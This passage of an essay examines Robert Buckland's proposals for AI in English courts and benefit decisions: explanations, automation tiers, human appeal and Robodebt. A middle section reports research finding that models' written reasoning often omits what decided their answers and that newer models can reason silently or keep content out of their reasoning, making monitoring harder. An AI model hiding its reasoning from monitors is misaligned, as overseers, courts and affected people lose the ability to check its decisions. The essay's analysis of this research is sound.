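Buckland's most detailed proposal is the "Legal AI Explainer", a second program that would translate an AI program's decision into legal reasons and link each step to principles and precedents. His example is a defendant who has pleaded guilty to possessing five grams of cocaine with intent to supply.

| Step in the explanation | Result | What the defendant could contest |
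|---|---|---|
| Five grams of cocaine, lesser role | 18 months | The quantity, his role and the choice of guideline category |
| No previous convictions, steps towards rehabilitation, no aggravating factors | 15 months | A missing or misread factor, but not how much each one counted |
| Guilty plea at the earliest opportunity | 10 months, after a one-third reduction | The timing of the plea and the arithmetic |
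| Suspension | Two years | Very little, because the explanation gives no reason for suspending the sentence |

The calculation is easy to follow, and a defendant who had played an even smaller part than the program assumed would know where to object. But the recommendation at the start of the explanation is a "24-month suspended sentence", which contradicts the ten months at the end. Buckland may have confused the prison term with the two-year period of suspension. The difference matters to the defendant because a court can send him to prison for the suspended term if he breaks the conditions of the sentence.

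The defendant also cannot tell how much of the three-month reduction for mitigation came from his clean record and how much from his rehabilitation. Human judges often leave this unclear too, but Buckland promises a breakdown of each factor's weight. If the program had overlooked a drug treatment course, the defendant could point out the mistake without knowing how much it had affected the sentence.

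He also could not contest a factor that the explanation left out. If his postcode had also affected the program's output, the explanation might still show the same calculation. This is not much of a problem for a decision tree that works through the sentencing guidelines, because the explanation is a record of the steps. With a language model, there is no such guarantee. The explanation would be one program's account of what another had done, and someone would have to check whether it was true.

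### Can a language model explain its own decision?

In the Saxton Bampfylde interview, Buckland says that the technology to explain decisions "exists" and must be part of the process when public authorities use AI. His May 2025 paper was more cautious. It said that building Legal AI Explainers would require a new field of study combining law, computer science and linguistics.

The tools Buckland cites for explaining AI decisions mostly belong to an earlier generation. LIME, from 2016, makes small changes to the input and observes how the output changes, but Buckland acknowledges that its results can be inconsistent. SHAP, from 2017, uses a method from game theory to assign each input a share of the result. He finds it more consistent, but slow and hard for lay people to understand. Attention maps highlight the words a neural network weighted most heavily, though researchers have disputed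 since 2019 whether those words drive the result. At best, these tools show which inputs mattered, but not whether those inputs justified the decision in law.

Newer language models seem to offer something better, because many write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw this as an opportunity to detect an AI system's intention to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and that the opportunity might not last.

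A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now nearly two years old, but a court would face a similar problem with a fluent explanation that omits the decisive factor.

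In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide things there. By November, OpenAI's researchers expected monitoring this reasoning to get harder as models became more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better initial training helps models reason without writing anything down, and that some later training can increase their control over what they do write. The researchers called their measures imperfect proxies.

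On 2 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

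The results show that an official cannot assume the written reasoning contains everything that led to the answer. This is a problem for the Leveson submission, which proposes that evaluators read AI agents' reasoning and check that the agents reach the right conclusions "for the right reasons". But the tests did not involve legal decisions, and the institute gave no figure for how often models omit things in ordinary use, so the results do not show that an AI explanation of a benefit refusal would usually be false.

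A convincing but false explanation could be worse than none. Research at University College Dublin, described in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, found that explaining how the AI works increased people's trust in AI-assisted rulings and made them less inclined to appeal when they lost. That effect is welcome if the explanation is accurate, but a false one may lead people to give up appeals they should have won.

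The woman's lawyer could check the program without relying on its own account. An expert could correct the distance she can walk, leave the rest of her file unchanged, and run the claim again. Buckland suggests explanations of this kind, which show what would have happened on different facts, and the EU court thought they might be enough. The expert would have to repeat the test many times because language models can give different answers to the same question. The department would also need to have kept the exact version that scored her claim, which would take careful record-keeping if it changed the program's weights as often as Buckland recommends.

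## Which decisions may be automated, and the right to a human appeal

Tests like these need an expert, and few people refused a benefit can afford one. Most depend on the simpler protection of having a person decide their case, or review it if they object. In his second Harvard paper, Buckland uses six rules and four tiers of cases to work out how much of a decision courts can leave to AI.

### Six rules for AI in court

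1. **Algorithmic humility:** the system must recognise cases beyond its competence and pass them to a human.
2. **Opt-in consent:** at first, AI should decide only the cases of people who have chosen it.
3. **Contextual sensitivity:** the system should report patterns across cases, such as a jump in speeding tickets at one spot, which might mean a faulty camera.
4. **Continuous human oversight:** people must audit the system, re-examine a random sample of its decisions and hear appeals.
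5. **Ethical transparency:** the system must explain its decisions in plain language.
6. **Adaptive learning:** the system may improve through human feedback, but legal experts must approve any significant change.

Humility, consent and oversight protect the individual most. Buckland illustrates humility with the example of a Mr Johnson, who drove after drinking because his wife was dangerously ill and the hospital was very near. An English court normally disqualifies drink-drivers, but it can spare one who proves "special reasons" connected with the offence. Buckland wants the case to go to a human if Mr Johnson's statement contains words such as "emergency" or "hospital".

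A list of words would miss a lot. Mr Johnson might write that his wife had stopped breathing and the ambulance was forty minutes away, without using either word. A language model would probably still understand him, so the rule is more workable than Buckland's illustration suggests. But no program can react to what a defendant leaves out. If Mr Johnson has never heard of special reasons, he may plead guilty without explaining anything. A form that asked every defendant about emergencies would help him more than better software would.

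Humility also depends on the system detecting its own limits, and a system that confidently misreads a statement will not pass it on. Random sampling is meant to find such mistakes. Suppose a program decides 100,000 small claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Judges who re-examined one case in a hundred would look at 1,000 and, if they missed nothing, find about 20 errors. They could then estimate the error rate well and correct those 20 cases, but roughly 1,980 other people would still have the wrong result. Buckland expects sampling to help correct systematic errors, but he does not require the court to reopen cases the system has already decided.

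Buckland supports opt-in consent because it respects people's preferences and lets courts compare AI decisions with human ones. The comparison would be unreliable, because people with simple cases are more likely to choose the quick route, which would make the AI look better than it is. The choice may also not be very free, because someone who needs the money will choose a program that can decide today over a judge who is available in a year. Buckland does not say when the voluntary stage would end, or what happens in a civil claim when only one side wants a judge.

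### Four tiers of cases

Under Buckland's scheme, trained legal professionals would use AI tools to sort cases into tiers.

| Tier | Who decides | Buckland's examples | Route to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human | Serious crime, constitutional challenges, cases involving children or people with mental health problems | A human decides from the start |
| 1 | A human, with AI research and analysis | Moderate criminal offences, larger civil claims, employment disputes | A human decides from the start |
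| 2 | AI, with human safeguards | Minor traffic cases, small claims | The system flags difficult cases, and people can appeal to a judge |
| 3 | AI alone | Uncontested parking fines, automatic statutory penalties | Every decision must explain the right to a human review |

In a tier 1 unfair dismissal claim, AI might search years of company records for signs of discrimination, while the judge would decide which witnesses to believe. Cases can move between tiers. A motorist contesting a £60 parking fine might argue that people with poor eyesight cannot read the signs. That argument raises a question of discrimination, so the system should send the case to a human. Buckland designed the tiers for courts, but if a benefits office adopted them, the woman's disability claim would belong in tier 0 or 1, since it depends on her health and her credibility.

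Tier 3 relies heavily on the word "uncontested". A motorist may leave a fine uncontested because she accepts it, or because the letter went to her old address. Some people convicted under the Single Justice Procedure learned of the case only after their conviction.

Buckland expects critics to call this two-tier justice, with "real" justice for serious cases and automated justice for minor ones. He replies that humans would oversee every tier and appeals would be easy, so the scheme merely puts judges' time where it is most needed. Judges freed from routine work could consider the remaining cases more thoroughly.

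Courts already use simpler procedures for smaller disputes, so different treatment is not unfair in itself. Buckland's reply is less convincing about appeals. Few people will lose a day's wages to fight a £60 fine, even a wrong one, and those who are poor, ill or unsure of their English are the least likely to try. The scheme also does not guarantee that judges will keep the time it saves, since a government short of money could appoint fewer of them.

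The justice minister Sarah Sackman has also warned of a "two-tier system", but she meant one in which the big City law firms use the latest AI and the courts are "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*).

### The submission written with Palantir

Tier 3 partly conflicts with the Leveson submission annexed to the same paper, in which Buckland and William Rees oppose AI making any decision that might affect the outcome of a case. The submission concerns only the criminal courts, so AI could decide small claims and council parking fines in England, which are civil matters, without breaking the submission's rule. But speeding and television licence offences are criminal, and Buckland raises the possibility of automated sentences for both.

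The two documents might also be about different technology. Buckland and Rees object particularly to statistical machine learning that makes "judgements based on predicted outcomes", and a program that issues a fixed penalty does not make predictions. Buckland does not make this distinction, though it would be a sensible one. He describes tier 3 as AI operating independently, and the submission makes no exception for fixed penalties.

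The submission's proposals also come closer to deciding outcomes than its rule implies. An "Allocations Assistant" would help magistrates estimate the likely sentence, which affects whether they or the Crown Court try the case. Another tool would review charging decisions and flag unusual ones. A human would make each decision, but people often defer to a machine's advice, as the radiologists did.

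Both authors clearly declared their interests. Rees, a former barrister, was a deployment strategist at Palantir and wrote on the company's behalf. Buckland wrote as an individual and listed his fellowship, chambers and law firms. Readers cannot check some of the evidence, because it comes from projects in hospitals and government agencies whose details the authors say they cannot publish. They also describe an "Ontology", a layer of software that links data to real things such as judges and cases, as critical. Ontology is Palantir's name for a central part of its product. A ministry that took this advice would come close to specifying Palantir's software before asking for bids.

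### What Parliament has already allowed

Parliament has legislated for something close to tier 3. As Lord Chancellor, Buckland introduced the Judicial Review and Courts Bill in July 2021, two months before he left office, and it became law in April 2022. It provides for automatic online convictions, in which an adult charged with a specified minor offence that cannot lead to prison may choose to plead guilty online and accept a standard fine, without a magistrate considering the case. The government proposed starting with travelling without a ticket and fishing without a licence.

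This procedure protects people better than tier 3 in one respect, because it cannot convict anyone who fails to reply. A magistrates' court can also set aside a conviction it considers unjust. Ministers must make regulations before the procedure can start, and they do not appear to have done so.

The Act's limits on judicial review, by contrast, have been in force since July 2022. If the woman lost her benefit appeal in the First-tier Tribunal, she would need permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal. If the Upper Tribunal refused permission, the High Court could now review that refusal only in exceptional cases, such as bad faith or a fundamental breach of fair procedure. The government argued that these challenges took up judges' time and very rarely succeeded.

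Courts can also now delay the effect of quashing an unlawful decision, or limit it to the future. For example, a judge who found the program behind thousands of benefit refusals unlawful could stop its use but leave the earlier refusals standing. The judge must consider the people who would lose out, and does not have to use the power. Buckland's original Bill would have created a presumption in favour of these limited remedies where they offered adequate redress, but the House of Lords removed that presumption.

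People already had rights to information and human intervention when a machine alone made a significant decision about them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote those rights and made such decisions easier to automate. Previously, an organisation generally needed the person's explicit consent, a contract that made the decision necessary, or authority in law. Now it needs one of these only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The woman's medical evidence is sensitive, so the department would still need either her explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

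Buckland's rules are stricter than the Act. At least initially, he would require consent even when the data is not sensitive, and he wants people to be able to appeal to a human judge. The Act guarantees intervention only by the organisation that made the decision, so a second official in the same benefits office could provide it.

### Why appeals did not stop Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a severe test of Buckland's main safeguard, the right to a human appeal, because people could appeal to a human throughout. The fault lay in how the government averaged a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a waiter earns 1,000 dollars a week for 26 weeks, then earns nothing and claims unemployment benefit for the other 26. His tax record shows only the annual total of 26,000 dollars, which averages to 500 dollars a week. He therefore appears to have hidden 500 dollars a week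 while claiming benefit, and the government demands money back.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government kept using averaging until November 2019.

Each ruling settled one person's debt and did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on social security, so other claimants and their lawyers could not rely on them. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, but it left Carney's rulings unchallenged and carried on. Many people never appealed, because they could not understand the debt notices or no longer had payslips from years earlier.

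Going to court did not immediately help either. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. It dropped Deanna Amato's debt too, but her case continued, and that November the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme recommended that the tribunal publish its important first-level decisions and that departments bring them to senior officials' attention.

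The same could happen in England. First-tier Tribunal decisions on benefits do not bind later tribunals, and most are not published. If the department revises its decision on the woman's claim in her favour before the hearing, her appeal normally lapses, so she may get her money without a judge having examined the program.

Random sampling could expose a fault that individual appeals miss. In Australia, though, the department already had rulings against averaging and did not act on them. Buckland wants the system to flag unusual patterns for people to investigate. But he does not propose requiring a public body that loses an appeal because of a fault in its system to check other cases for the same fault and stop using the system until it is fixed.

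### Whether people would accept a robot judge

In his first Harvard paper, Buckland noted that if people distrust AI courts, more of them will appeal to human judges, and the courts will lose much of the time they hoped to save by automating.

He drew on two experiments by Benjamin Minhao Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, published in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants rated the fairness of imagined legal proceedings, which varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the parties had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. They rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer, but a hearing and an interpretable decision each narrowed the gap. In some circumstances, they rated proceedings before an AI judge as no less fair than those before a human. The gap seemed to come from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness rather than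 a belief that it could not understand the litigant's point of view.

The participants had nothing at stake, so people who had lost their benefits or liberty might react differently. A hearing may also make a bad decision feel fair without improving it. The finding that hearings help is awkward for Buckland's tiers, because fully automated processing removes them.

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, opposes AI judging on principle. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he wrote in June 2026 that AI could help judges with the mass of material in complex fraud cases, but lacked the ability to empathise with people and "their failings and their follies". He also thought people would accept a decision against them less readily from a machine. The experiments support his view that there is a gap, but give less support to his explanation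 of it. Buckland's reading of the Solomon story is close to Sumption's view of judging, but unlike Sumption, Buckland expects public confidence in machines to grow.

Senior judges still in office are keener on the technology. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), given in May, the head of civil justice predicted that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work. That prediction leaves open whether AI should ever give the final answer, but the judges' October position statement rules this out.

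The Crown Court trials announced in June stay within Buckland's tier 1. The Ministry of Justice plans to test assistants that summarise documents, research precedents and manage case files, and Scottish Legal News reported the ministry's assurance that these assistants would play no part in judicial decisions. *UK Government to develop artificial intelligence legal assistants* (So, 2026) adds that judges want to use AI to find cases ready for trial and to group similar ones. The ministry's press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, also promises a tool to help judges list trials. Listing affects how long a defendant waits in prison for a trial, so it also needs some route of challenge, even though it does not determine guilt.

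Andrew Thomas, vice-chairman of the Criminal Bar Association, called for clear guidance on using such tools safely to help judges and lawyers, not replace them. Sumption doubted that the gains would be as large as ministers hoped.

### AI-written claims and the cost of a challenge

AI is also making it cheaper to challenge decisions. For little or no money, the woman could ask a chatbot to draft her grounds of appeal, organise her medical evidence and explain the tribunal's rules.

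In September 2026, Buckland focused on the abuse of this. He told a conference on legal costs that AI could turn a grievance into a claim, witness statements and a list of authorities, and that the machine "never gets tired". Having to pay a lawyer used to restrain people from writing too much. According to So, Buckland now wants judges to restrain them by ordering people to pay costs when they use AI unreasonably.

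He does not want new rules, because the civil courts can already penalise unreasonable conduct. He suggested that courts warn people at the start of a case that they may use AI but must check its facts and authorities and keep their documents relevant and proportionate. He would treat a person who honestly believes a false statement from a chatbot differently from one who keeps citing a case after learning that it does not exist. He has less sympathy for lawyers, who he said "own" whatever they put before the court.

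This is a fair distinction, and opponents should not have to pay to answer hundreds of pages of invented law. But someone without a lawyer may struggle to predict what a judge will consider unreasonable, and the fear of a large bill could deter good claims as well as bad ones. The warning would need to make clear that an honest mistake will not normally lead to a penalty if it is corrected promptly.

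The woman would not risk having to pay the other side's costs in her benefit appeal, because the tribunal that hears it cannot order either side to pay them. In judicial review, the loser usually pays the winner's costs, even if both have behaved well. She would probably have to take that risk if she wanted a court to examine the program behind thousands of refusals, and not just her own claim.
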